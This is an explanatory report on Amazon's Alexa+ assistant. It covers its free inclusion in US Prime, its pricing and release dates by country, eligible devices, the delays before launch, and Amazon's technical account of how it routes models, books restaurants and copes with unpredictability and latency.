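# Alexa+ as a free benefit of Amazon Prime

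## What Alexa+ is and when Prime members got it free

Alexa+ is Amazon's assistant built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It succeeds Alexa, the voice assistant Amazon launched in 2014 with its Echo speakers. People can talk to Alexa+ through an Echo speaker or type to it in a browser or phone app. Amazon Prime members in the United States have had it at no extra charge since its general release on 4 February 2026. Prime is Amazon's paid membership, which bundles fast delivery with video, music and other benefits.

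Amazon promised the benefit almost a year before the general release. When it announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote in its live blog of the event that the product would cost $19.99 a month and be free for all Prime members. Silicon UK ran the headline *Amazon’s Generative AI Alexa+ Is Free For All Prime Members* at the time, although the public could not use the product yet.

On the release day, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported that Alexa+ was free "starting today" to all US Prime members. The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* (2026) reproduces a post by Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, that gives the exact date.

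Alexa+ had been in a trial called Early Access since March 2025, which was free for everyone in it, with or without Prime. The 4 February release therefore changed little for Prime households already in the trial, which still paid nothing extra. It mattered more to Prime members who had not got in, and to people outside Prime, who now had to pay for the full version.

### Why the offer is sometimes dated to October

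The October date comes from an article on the technology site Engadget, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026), which described the offer on 20 October as "now free for all Amazon Prime members". Alexa+ had by then been free to them for more than eight months, though a reader could easily take the wording for an announcement.

Engadget's editors apparently didn't consider the article news. In the page's code, they labelled it a "Short Article" with the intent "Evergreen", a publishing term for material that stays useful over time. They had labelled an earlier article, *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free* (Moon, 2026), "News" and "Short-Term". That article, published on 19 August, covered Amazon's opening of Alexa+ to US owners of Fire TV, its television software and streaming sticks.

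*Your Amazon Prime Subscription Comes With An Alexa Upgrade* (Roepel, 2026) described the same benefit on the site BGR before Engadget did, late on 27 September US time (28 September UTC). Static Media owns both sites. Engadget labels the source of its article idea "O&O Hits", which probably means pieces that did well on sites the company owns and operates. If so, Engadget timed its October article in response to web traffic, not to anything Amazon did. This is a guess from a label, but it fits the near-identical titles.

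A note dated 1 September 2026 on Amazon's US release page is better evidence, and it predates both articles. In it, Amazon (2026) wrote that Alexa+ "became free for Prime members in February 2026". Amazon said it added the note to describe the different ways of getting Alexa+ more clearly, so it may have already noticed some confusion.

Amazon's announcements and news coverage from October show no change to the US Prime offer. All of the company's Alexa news that month was about new devices and a launch in Japan. Amazon still described the assistant as "free with Prime" on its main Alexa+ page in late November. The original announcement page, which Amazon (2025) has since revised, included the same offer in early December.

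### What the original Alexa did, and what is new

Echo is Amazon's line of smart speakers. The Dot is the small one, and the Show has a screen. When an Echo detects its wake word, normally "Alexa", it starts recording, sends the request to Amazon's computers and plays the reply.

The original Alexa's system for interpreting requests was fairly rigid. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) describes it as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules that turned a spoken phrase into an action. It worked well for requests like "what's the weather?" or "turn on the lights" but badly for conversation, which Amazon had never designed it for. People adapted by speaking in short, set phrases, and a former Amazon scientist told Goldman that customers were "talking in Alexa language".

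Outside companies could add functions to the original Alexa through "skills", which are roughly like phone apps. There were about 100,000 skills by late 2024, according to Del Rey's *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (2024).

A large language model is instead a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules someone wrote. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it learns to produce language on almost any subject. With other software around it, the model can also choose a tool for a request and fill in the details, without anyone having to write a rule for each way of asking. A researcher who had interned on the Alexa team gave Goldman an example of the aim, in which a person says "I can't see, turn it all on" and the lights come on.

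In a home, the difference should show up in several ways:

- One sentence can set up several actions. Panay's example, in an interview for Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, was a request to start dimming the lights at 8:30 every night and then lock the doors. By his count the same routine used to take at least a dozen and a half steps in the Alexa app.
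- A request can be vague. On its announcement page Amazon gives the case of someone who wants the song that Bradley Cooper sings at the start of "that country music movie" and has forgotten both titles.
- A conversation can carry on from one device to another, with the earlier part still available. A person might start on an Echo in the kitchen and continue on a phone.
- Alexa+ can store facts and use them later. If a user has mentioned that a daughter is vegetarian, suggestions for a family dinner should take that into account.
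- It can work from documents. A parent can forward emails from a school and ask for all the early dismissals to go into the calendar.
- It can carry out agentic tasks, meaning requests that it completes through another service, such as booking a table through OpenTable or ordering an Uber.

Amazon chose these examples to sell the product. In the most ambitious one, Alexa+ gets a broken oven fixed by finding a repair service on the website Thumbtack, arranging the visit and reporting back, with no supervision. It is hard to tell how far along this is. When Amazon revised its announcement page in July 2026, it still wrote that Alexa+ "will be able to" do this, but its US release page already lists home repairs among the services customers can schedule.

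Some items on the list are also only partly new. The original Alexa could run routines if the user built them in the app. In September 2023, Amazon (2023) announced that people would be able to email an event to Alexa to add it to the family calendar, which is close to the school example. The main changes are how loosely a person can phrase a request and how much a single request can do.

### The delay between the preview and the launch

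Amazon first showed an Alexa based on a large language model at its 2023 device event, held on 20 September according to the company's live blog (2023). David Limp, who then ran the devices division, said "Alexa, let's chat" and asked about his favourite football team. The assistant replied in a livelier voice than usual and wrote a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. Amazon said US customers would "soon" be able to try some of these features on Echo devices they already owned.

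They waited a long time. Amazon announced Alexa+ 17 months later, and the full US release came almost a year after that.

In the spring of 2024, Goldman asked more than a dozen former employees about the delay. One said the new model had failed Amazon's internal "go/no-go" criteria for release. Others gave several reasons why it was not good enough, including a shortage of training data. The Alexa team had a huge stock of recorded requests, but these were mostly short commands, so there were few real conversations for the model to learn from and engineers had to generate artificial ones. According to a former research scientist, Amazon had trained the model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, a rival model of the time.

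Former staff also described a problem with actions such as switching on a lamp, which require the assistant to send a precisely formed instruction to other software. The language models of mid-2024 did this inconsistently and sometimes made things up. The original Alexa was dull in conversation but handled lamps and timers, and customers would have noticed if the new one did not. One former manager concluded that Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but said his superiors did not want to hear it.

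Alexa's organisation also caused problems. It had large, separate divisions for areas such as the home, music and shopping, and each wanted to adjust the shared model for its own purposes. An adjustment that helped one division could make the assistant worse overall.

Amazon disputed much of this. A spokesperson called the details "dated" and said the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips. She denied that Alexa had ranked below other AI projects or that privacy concerns had kept the team from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude. Goldman's sources were almost all anonymous, and all had left Amazon, so they could only describe the project as it was when they left. Some of their complaints about management may simply reflect their own bad experiences there.

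The internal documents that Del Rey obtained five months later are harder to dismiss, because current employees wrote them for each other. They date from August to early November 2024. The new Alexa was still too slow to respond, which one memo called "a critical issue". Test users rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. Amazon had set at least three dates in 2024 for a public announcement and missed them all, the last on 14 November. Del Rey warned that the documents were a snapshot and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the problems.

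Amazon and its critics more or less agreed that technical difficulties slowed the project. Amazon's spokesperson told Del Rey that language models are good at conversation, but that getting them to carry out actions reliably is much harder. When Panay announced Alexa+ in February 2025, he also blamed technology, saying it had limited Amazon "right until this moment", and did not mention the company's organisation. The technical explanation has the best support because the evidence for it comes from both sides, but a better-run project might still have succeeded sooner.

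The leaked documents show that Amazon was considering a subscription fee for the new Alexa in 2024. Staff expected it to start with just over 300 skills, and they warned in an August memo of a "high risk" that customers would resent paying for a product that did less with outside services than the old one. Six months later, Amazon announced that Prime members would not have to pay. That would have been a sensible response to the warning, but nothing in the documents connects the two.

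### From Early Access to the October launches

Early Access opened on Monday 31 March 2025 without several of the features that Amazon had shown a month earlier. *Amazon’s AI assistant Alexa+ launches with some missing features*, a Washington Post report that also ran in The Spokesman-Review, used internal documents to list them. Alexa+ could not yet order takeout from Grubhub in conversation or recognise family members by sight to remind them of chores, and it had no browser version. People could upload documents but not delete them, and Amazon expected to need a few weeks to fix that.

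Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025) reported that only a small number of people had access to Alexa+ at first. They needed one of the newer Echo Show models. By July 2025 Amazon reported millions of users but had still not given a date for the full release.

The main dates, from the first preview to the most recent launch, are these:

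- 20 September 2023: Amazon previews a conversational Alexa.
- 26 February 2025: Amazon announces Alexa+ in New York and promises it free to Prime members.
- 31 March 2025: Early Access begins in the US.
- 5 January 2026: Amazon brings Alexa+ to the web at Alexa.com for people in Early Access, a launch that PYMNTS's *Amazon Comes After Siri With Alexa+ Web and Mobile Browser* (2026) dates to that Monday.
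- 4 February 2026: Amazon releases Alexa+ to everyone in the US, at no extra charge for Prime members.
- August 2026: Amazon extends free access to US owners of compatible Fire TV devices, with or without Prime.
- 8 October 2026: Amazon announces three Alexa Tablets, which Keith (2026), in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, presents as having Alexa+ built in.
- 28 October 2026: Amazon (2026) announces five more devices for the home. They are a new Echo Dot, an Echo Studio speaker with a camera, a bedside clock called Echo Time, the Echo Show 16 and a photo frame.
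- 29 October 2026: Early Access begins in Japan, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). It is free for now, and Prime members there will pay nothing extra after the full release either.

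## The published terms: who pays, on which devices and in which countries

Amazon offers four ways to use Alexa+ in the United States, and only one has its own price. It describes three on its US release page and added the fourth, for Fire TV, on 19 August 2026.

| Version | Price | What a household gets | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ with Prime | No extra charge | Full, unlimited use for everyone in the home | Compatible Echo, Fire TV and tablet devices, the Alexa app, Alexa.com |
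| Alexa+ Standard plan | $19.99 a month | The same | The same |
| Alexa+ chat | Free | Text chat, with limits on use | The Alexa app and Alexa.com |
| Alexa+ on Fire TV | Free | Voice search, questions and basic smart home commands | Compatible Fire TV devices |

The name "Standard plan" comes from Amazon's help page *General Questions about Alexa+*. The plan gives a household the same assistant as Prime does, without the other Prime benefits.

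The free chat is much narrower. Amazon says only that access "will be limited based on use", so people can't tell in advance how many questions they will get. Someone without Prime can type to Alexa+ on a phone, but their Echo still runs the original Alexa.

According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, people who join Prime through Alexa get Alexa+ automatically, while those who join through another Amazon service have to activate it themselves. They can do this on the Alexa+ web page or by telling an Echo to upgrade.

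Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* restricts the assistant to personal accounts in a supported country and language. To use Alexa+ on an Echo registered to a business account, the owner must reset the device to factory settings and set it up again with a personal account.

Members lose full use of Alexa+ when their Prime membership ends. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that members who cancel Prime keep the assistant until their membership period runs out, but those who deactivate Alexa+ on its web page lose it immediately. Their Echo devices then go back to the original Alexa. The free chat remains available, and customers cannot deactivate it.

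### What the Fire TV offer includes

Before August, people without Prime had to pay for Alexa+ on a television. Amazon then dropped the charge for US owners of compatible Fire TV devices, which it upgrades automatically.

Descriptions of the offer seem to conflict over smart home features. Amazon's main Alexa+ page advertises "conversational search and smart home controls" for Fire TV. But Mehta (2026) wrote in Android Authority's *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* that the offer leaves out Routines and "other home automation modes".

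Both descriptions are correct, because the free version lets people control devices but not automate them. People can give single commands in the moment, such as asking Alexa+ to dim the lights, lock the front door or show the live picture from a Ring camera (Ring is Amazon's brand of doorbells and security cameras).

Three things still require Prime or the Standard plan:

- Routines, which are saved sets of actions that run at a chosen time or after a chosen event.
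- "Advanced Home Modes", which Amazon describes as a way to automate the devices in a household.
- Access to specific moments from a Ring camera, as opposed to the live picture.

A Fire TV owner without Prime can tell Alexa+ to turn off the lamps at eleven but can't set up an Alexa+ routine to do it every night. TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) makes the same distinction. Mehta's own article also lists lighting and live camera feeds among Alexa+'s features on a television, so the conflict was mostly about wording.

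The offer covers only the television and only in the US, although Amazon says it may add other devices and regions. An Echo in the same room stays on the original Alexa unless someone in the household has Prime or pays for the Standard plan, so a home could have two assistants that respond to the same name.

### Which devices qualify

Most Echo devices from the past several years work with Alexa+. Prospero, in *Alexa+ now available for everyone*, gave readers of the technology site Tom's Guide a rule of thumb: pretty much anything except a first-generation Echo speaker. That is nearly right, but there are exceptions. The more detailed lists, mainly from BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+* and Amazon's own announcements, come to this:

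- **Speakers:** the Echo, Echo Dot and Echo Dot Kids from the second generation on, the Echo Pop, the second-generation Echo Spot, the Echo Dot Max and recent versions of the Echo Studio. The Echo Dot, Echo Studio and Echo Time that Amazon announced in October 2026 also qualify.
- **Smart displays:** the Echo Show 5 and Show 5 Kids, the latest Show 8, the Show 11 and the new Show 16.
- **Televisions:** all current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions, and some Hisense and Panasonic sets with Alexa+ built in.
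- **Tablets:** many Fire tablets, and the new Alexa Tablets, which Keith prices from $229.
- **Phones and computers:** anything that runs the Alexa app or opens Alexa.com in a browser. These need no Amazon hardware at all.

Amazon's *All-new Alexa+*, a 2025 Q&A that survives as a copy on another company's site, has the best detail on Fire tablets. It states that Alexa+ requires version 8 or later of Fire OS, the tablets' operating system, and can't be used in Kids mode. Amazon may have changed these rules since. BGR separately lists the Fire 7 tablet as incompatible.

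Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices* lists seven early models that will not get Alexa+: the first-generation Echo, Echo Dot, Echo Plus and Echo Spot, the Echo Tap, and the first two generations of the Echo Show. They keep working with the original Alexa. A Prime member who owns nothing newer can still use Alexa+ on a phone or computer, but not by talking to the old speaker.

BGR also listed the Echo Hub, Echo Auto, Echo Buds and an Echo Studio (presumably the older version) as unsupported for now. The list dates from when the browser version was still in Early Access, so it may be out of date.

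The same goes for speakers from other companies with "Alexa Built-in", Amazon's label for outside products that run its assistant. An Amazon spokesperson told Tom's Guide at the February 2025 announcement that Alexa+ did not support them. Amazon now has a help page about their compatibility, which suggests that at least some may work, so owners would need to check their exact model.

### What still costs extra

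Prime covers the use of Alexa+, but Amazon states on the US release page that Ring features require additional subscriptions. For example, Alexa+ can summarize the day's camera events, such as a delivery or a visit from the dog walker, but this feature from Amazon's launch event needs a Ring subscription.

Prime includes ad-free listening from a catalogue of 100 million songs on Amazon Music, but mainly in shuffle mode. To pick particular songs, members need Amazon Music Unlimited, which costs extra, though they get a discount. They pay separately for subscriptions to other companies' music services. Prime Video also has some titles that viewers must rent or buy.

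People also pay for anything Alexa+ orders or books for them, such as an Uber ride. Prime includes Grubhub+, which removes the delivery fee on eligible restaurant orders, but customers still pay for the food.

### Why Alexa+ costs more without Prime

Prime costs $14.99 a month in the US, or $139 for a year paid in advance. Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026) gave the same annual price on 1 October and noted that Amazon had not raised it in more than four years. Amazon charges about half price to people aged 18 to 24 and to college students, and offers another discount, Prime Access, to people who receive certain government assistance.

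The table compares a year of each option, before tax and without free trials.

| Plan | Cost per month | Cost per year | Saving per year against Alexa+ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ Standard plan | $19.99 | $239.88 | – |
| Prime, monthly payment | $14.99 | $179.88 | $60.00 |
| Prime, annual payment | $11.58 | $139.00 | $100.88 |
| Young adult or student Prime, monthly payment | $7.49 | $89.88 | $150.00 |
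| Young adult or student Prime, annual payment | $5.75 | $69.00 | $170.88 |
| Prime Access | $6.99 | $83.88 | $156.00 |

Alexa+ alone therefore costs $5 a month more than a Prime membership that includes it. For any household that can get Prime, it is probably a better choice than the Standard plan, even if the household wants nothing else from Amazon.

The Standard plan's price of $19.99 a month can still be useful to Amazon. Without that plan, a person interested in Alexa+ would have to decide whether Prime is worth $14.99 a month. With both on offer, they may compare the two instead, and Prime is clearly the better deal. Marketers call the worse option a decoy. The $19.99 price also lets Amazon present the Prime benefit as worth about $240 a year, whether or not many people would pay that.

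Amazon may simply have chosen $19.99 a month to match its competitors. When Amazon announced the price in 2025, the technology site 9to5Google pointed out that AI subscriptions, including ChatGPT Plus and Google's Gemini Advanced, typically cost about $20 a month. That would explain the price but not why Amazon included Alexa+ in Prime, which costs less. The effect on buyers is the same whatever the reason for the price.

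The price gap between Prime and Alexa+ alone is wider in the UK and Australia than in the US. In the UK, Prime costs £8.99 a month, and Alexa+ alone will cost more than twice as much, £19.99, after Early Access (Amazon, 2026). In Australia, Prime costs AU$12.99 a month, and the planned price for Alexa+ alone is AU$29.99.

International Business Times' *Amazon Australia Raises Monthly Prime Rates to AU$12.99 Ahead of Black Friday* (2026) reported a 30% increase in the monthly price of Prime in Australia in October, less than three months after Alexa+ arrived there. The timing alone does not show that Alexa+ caused the increase. In 2025, 9to5Google suspected that the odd pricing meant Amazon might raise the price of Prime in the US, but Amazon had not done so by October 2026.

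Alexa+ costs nothing extra for a member who would keep Prime anyway. Someone who joins or keeps Prime only for Alexa+ pays $14.99 a month for the assistant.

Prime members can also lose benefits while the price stays the same. Money Talks News argued that Amazon had no need to raise the price, and counted six benefits that the company had taken away. Members get Alexa+ as part of a bundle, and Amazon can add or remove benefits.

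### Terms by country

Outside the US, only Canada has moved past Early Access. The table combines the US dates with Amazon's (2026) list of launches and prices, last updated on 28 October 2026.

| Country | Start of Early Access | Status at the end of October 2026 | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 March 2025 | General release, 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | General release, 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 plus tax |
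| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | Early Access | 399 pesos, later |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | Early Access | £19.99, later |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| France | 26 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | Early Access | R$99.90, later |
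| Australia | 6 August 2026 | Early Access | AU$29.99, later |
| India | 16 September 2026 | Early Access | ₹2,000, later |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Early Access | ¥3,000, later |

Amazon says that Prime will include Alexa+ after the trial in Australia, Brazil and Japan. For Mexico, the UK and the five EU countries, it gives only a future price for people without Prime. This clearly implies that Prime will include Alexa+ there too, but Amazon does not say so explicitly. It gives no end date for any of the trials.

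Amazon's Canadian terms follow the US pattern, with unlimited use for Prime households, a limited free text chat and a paid plan for everyone else. *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (Quintet, 2026) reported the same three options on the day of the release. One reader later commented under the article that Amazon had emailed to say their Echo Dot would lose Alexa+ in 30 days. This is a single anonymous comment, but it fits the published terms for someone without Prime when a trial ends.

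The assistant itself also differs between countries. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* that the browser version did not reach the UK until July 2026. At the Canadian release, Amazon still described Uber bookings as "coming soon". In Japan, restaurant bookings and food deliveries are planned for later, so Prime members there currently get fewer features than those in the US.

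### Where "all Prime members" is not yet true

Hively's phrase "free for all Amazon Prime members" is a fair summary of the US offer, except for business accounts and unsupported devices. The offer also covers the cheaper US memberships, because Amazon says they come with the same benefits as regular Prime.

Calling Alexa+ a free Prime benefit is less accurate in the eleven Early Access countries, where it is free for anyone who gets in, with or without Prime, and a Prime membership doesn't guarantee a place. Customers must buy a new eligible device or register a compatible one and wait for an invitation. In Japan, Amazon sends these invitations in stages.

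India will be an exception even after the trial. Amazon sells cheaper versions of Prime there, Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition, and neither will include Alexa+. Their members will have to pay ₹2,000 a month for it, the same as people with no membership.

Alexa+ has not yet officially launched for Prime members in countries missing from the table. Amazon plans to add more than ten countries in 2027 but doesn't name them in its list.

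## How Alexa+ handles a request, according to Amazon's technical accounts

Amazon has described how Alexa+ works in blog posts, interviews and instructions for outside developers, covering some steps in detail and others only in outline. These accounts are good evidence of how Amazon designed the assistant, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because Amazon sells it.

The table lists the steps from request to reply when someone says "Alexa, book a table for four on Friday and dim the lights" to an Echo speaker. Steps marked "inferred" are deduced from how Echo devices already worked or from the steps around them.

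| Step | What happens in this example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | The Echo detects "Alexa" and starts recording | Inferred from earlier Echo devices |
| Upload | The Echo sends the recording to Amazon's computers | Inferred from earlier Echo devices |
| Speech recognition | Software turns the recording into words | Inferred from earlier Echo devices |
| Choice of model | A routing system picks a model for the request | Documented |
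| Choice of tool | Alexa+ picks a restaurant service and the controls for the lights | Documented in outline |
| Follow-up questions | Alexa+ asks which restaurant and what time | Documented |
| Call to the outside service | Alexa+ looks for a free table and books it | Documented in detail |
| Command to the lights | Alexa+ sends the lamps a lower brightness setting | Inferred |
| Confirmation | Alexa+ checks the details with the customer | Documented for local services and purchases |
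| Reply | Alexa+ answers by voice, on a screen or both | Documented |

### From sound to words

Alexa+ probably handles the first stages of a request much as the original Alexa does. Amazon has ended an option that let some Echo owners keep their recordings on the device.

People only need to say the wake word once and can then keep talking to Alexa+, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant*. The device therefore has to determine whether the next sentence is meant for Alexa+ or for someone else in the room.

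Alexa+ also responds to tone of voice. Daniel Rausch, then Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, gave an example in a podcast interview, Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026). When he asked about a Red Sox game he was anxious about, Alexa+ gave him the good news in an excited voice. A transcript would not capture his anxiety, so the system presumably passes on some information about the sound as well as the words.

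Rausch no longer runs Alexa. Aidan Marcuss replaced him in October, according to Dunya News' *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (2026).

### Which models Alexa+ uses

Alexa+ gets its large language models through Bedrock, a service on Amazon's cloud platform AWS that offers models from several companies. Amazon said in a February 2025 technical post that a routing system matches each request with the best model for it. The models include Amazon's Nova family and Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* gives much the same description.

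Rausch told Automated that more than 70 models support Alexa+. He was counting models that Amazon trains and fine-tunes for different jobs, so they aren't necessarily all comparable to ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, so several of the 70 could be versions of the same original model. A single request probably uses only a few of them.

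How much of the work Claude does was disputed in early 2025. In an email quoted by NBC Miami, an Amazon spokesperson wrote that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests". In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Rausch said that Amazon always starts with its own technology, and he praised Nova's price, speed and accuracy. In 2026 he still said that Amazon's models handled most of the traffic.

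Anthropic announced that Claude helps power Alexa+ and that its staff had worked closely with Amazon's for a year. This is compatible with Amazon's figures, which are counts of conversations, because Claude could handle a small share of the total but a larger share of the difficult requests.

Customers can't choose the model, and Rausch argued that they don't care which one they get. Amazon can therefore switch to a better model without customers having to do anything, but the assistant's behaviour could also change suddenly even if they haven't changed any settings. Amazon tunes each model to reflect the same personality so that Alexa+ sounds like one assistant. Customers can then pick a style, such as Brief or Sassy.

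### How Alexa+ connects to other services

Alexa+ can book a table through an API, a set of commands that lets one program use another. Amazon built a system around the models to make these API calls, and it can string several together. If a company has no suitable API, Amazon says Alexa+ can complete the task on a website as a person would. This is probably less reliable, because a company can redesign its website at any time.

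Amazon calls groups of tools and instructions that handle particular kinds of task "experts." Experts run both Amazon's services and other companies' services, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon says that Alexa+ is ‘model agnostic’*. The example would probably need one expert for restaurants and another for the smart home. The grouping presumably helps because Alexa+ can connect to tens of thousands of services and devices, far too many for a model to consider at once.

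Outside companies connect their services through software development kits, or SDKs. Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, announced three of them: the Alexa AI Action SDK, the Web Action SDK and the Multi-Agent SDK. The last was for companies that wanted to offer their own AI agent alongside Alexa. Amazon now lists a different set in Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*:

- The Category SDK covers restaurant reservations, food orders, home services, local bookings, tickets and rides. Amazon supplies the conversation and the company supplies the service behind it.
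- The MCP Toolkit gives companies more control over what customers see. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Its adoption for Alexa+ was part of an update in July 2026, described by Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*.
- The Smart Home AI Toolkit is for device makers. They upload a product's documentation or describe what it does, and the toolkit generates most of the connection.

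Only selected partners can use these kits for now. In the example, the customer hasn't named a booking service, so Alexa+ has to pick one. Amazon tells developers that Alexa+ can bring up their service based on "customer context and intent", even if the customer has never heard of it. Amazon doesn't explain there how Alexa+ chooses between two competitors.

### Booking the table

The restaurant booking is the part of the example that Amazon documents best. In Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK*, restaurant services connect through a fixed interface, which means that Amazon decides in advance which commands exist and what information each one needs. A separate developer page from Amazon sets out the commands for restaurants. With those, the booking would go roughly like this:

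1. The customer has given a day and a number of people, but no restaurant or time. Alexa+ may ask about the type of food, the time and the location, as Amazon explains in Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*.
2. Alexa+ asks the booking service for free tables. It sends the restaurant's ID, the number of people, and the start and end of the period to search. Seven in the evening on Friday 11 December 2026 has to appear as 2026-12-11T19:00. The service can return up to 50 free times.
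3. Alexa+ checks that it has permission to share the customer's full name, email address and mobile number. If it doesn't, it asks for permission.
4. Alexa+ sends the booking with those contact details. The service returns either a reservation number or an error.

There are separate errors for a party that is too large, a date too far ahead and a table that is no longer available. Some can include details, such as the largest party the restaurant accepts, so Alexa+ can tell the user more than that the request failed.

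Amazon demonstrated a very similar request at its Japanese launch event on 28 October. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes how a presenter asked for dinner for four at her favourite restaurant at 7 p.m. on 20 November, and Alexa+ replied that it would check for a free table. Customers in Japan can't make restaurant bookings this way yet.

### Why variable answers suit conversation better than lights

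Under the original Alexa's hand-written rules, "dim the lights" should have had the same result every time in the same home.

Amazon's writers had to prepare even the earlier Alexa's jokes in advance, including its answers to marriage proposals. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* reports that more than a million people had proposed to Alexa by 2017.

A language model usually picks each next word from several likely ones, with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer each time. This is good for conversation, for example when a child wants a different bedtime story every night.

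People want their lights to respond the same way each time they give the same command. If "dim" means 40% brightness on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, the customer will be annoyed, even though both are reasonable readings of the word. Amazon acknowledged in its technical post that unpredictability can be tolerable in a chat but isn't when a model controls devices in the home. Writing for Futurism about The Verge's test of Alexa+, Tangermann quotes the same objection, that language models "aren’t designed to be predictable".

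Developers can reduce the randomness, but a model may still respond differently if the customer changes a word or has just been talking about something else. It can also make the same mistake every time.

Amazon describes other ways to limit the variation. In one, called grounding, the software gives the model reliable information to base its answer on. For news, Amazon has agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other sources. Amazon also trains the models to behave as it wants and, according to Rausch, uses some of its models and other software as guardrails.

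The fixed interfaces probably help most with actions. The model can phrase its questions to the customer in many ways, but a booking has to arrive in one exact format, or the service returns an error. 9to5Mac describes the system as a hybrid of fixed rules and language models, and reports that Amazon executives admit it still has "edges to sand".

Checking for a fixed format can't catch every mistake. If Alexa+ books a table for the wrong Friday, the date will still be in the right form, the restaurant will accept it, and only the customer can spot the error.

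The original Alexa could also fail safely by telling the customer that it couldn't answer. Rausch said Amazon wanted Alexa+ to have "no dead ends". If Alexa+ can't do something, it should at least be able to discuss the task and explain where the customer can get it done. That is more helpful when the explanation is right, but it gives the model more chances to be wrong.

### Several steps in one request

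Even a fairly reliable assistant can often fail at requests with many steps. Suppose Alexa+ gets each step right 95% of the time, and a failure in one step does not affect the others. The example has at least three steps: understand the details, book the table and dim the lights. The chance that all three go right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. A household making one such request a day would see an error about once a week.

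| Number of steps | All succeed at 95% per step | All succeed at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

These percentages are hypothetical. Real failures tend to occur together, because a noisy kitchen, for example, can disrupt all three steps. If each step still succeeded 95% of the time, all three would therefore succeed somewhat more than 86% of the time.

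A system can also detect a failure and try again. If Alexa+ detected half of its failures and repeated those steps once, the 86% would rise to about 92%. But some steps are risky to repeat. If the restaurant's confirmation gets lost, a second attempt could book a second table. Amazon's developer page says the booking command may have an additional effect if Alexa+ sends it twice. The page also lists an error for overlapping reservations, which should catch some duplicate bookings.

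In its 2025 technical post, Amazon gave the example of a customer who asks for a lunch reservation and wants a friend to know about it, and said Alexa+ would book the table and text the friend. It isn't clear whether Alexa+ can handle both requests when the customer makes them in one sentence.

By contrast, *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes Moonraker, an unreleased project that Business Insider found in internal Amazon planning documents. Moonraker would carry out several related actions in sequence "rather than stopping after one task", which implies that Alexa+ often does stop after one. Its specialised chips could cost more than $100 million in 2026, and Amazon staff were debating whether to delay the project or scale it back.

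Both accounts could be true if Alexa+ handles only the combinations of tasks that Amazon has prepared for, such as a booking and a message, but this is a guess. A customer who wants to be sure can make two separate requests.

### Where delay arises and what the chips do

It takes time for the recording to reach Amazon's computers, a model to process the request, the restaurant's service to respond, and Alexa+ to produce a spoken answer. When a request needs several calls in sequence, the delays add up. The original Alexa had less to do for a simple command because it didn't need a large language model to interpret it.

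Amazon acknowledges a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Larger models generally give better answers but take longer, so one purpose of the routing system is presumably to save them for harder requests. Amazon also recommends its fixed interfaces to companies that need the shortest possible delay.

Alexa+ may also make a wait easier by telling the customer what it is doing. In the Japanese demonstration, it said it would check for a table, so the customer knew that something was happening. But some waits are still long. A reviewer whom Siegler quotes found that Alexa+ controlled the lights fast enough but took up to 15 seconds to handle some other requests.

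The newest Echo devices contain Amazon's AZ3 or AZ3 Pro chips. According to AWS, these devices process speech, other sound and images themselves, which allows more natural conversation. AWS says the large models run in the cloud. The chips probably help most at the start of a request, when the device has to pick out a voice and work out whether someone is talking to it.

Rausch said this matters more than it used to because people have longer conversations with Alexa+, and a person who is cooking may turn away mid-sentence to look at a pan. The microphones need to focus on that person while the device filters out background noise and the sound of its own speaker. Older Echo devices can still use Alexa+, but they may pick up speech less well in a noisy room.

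### Memory across conversations

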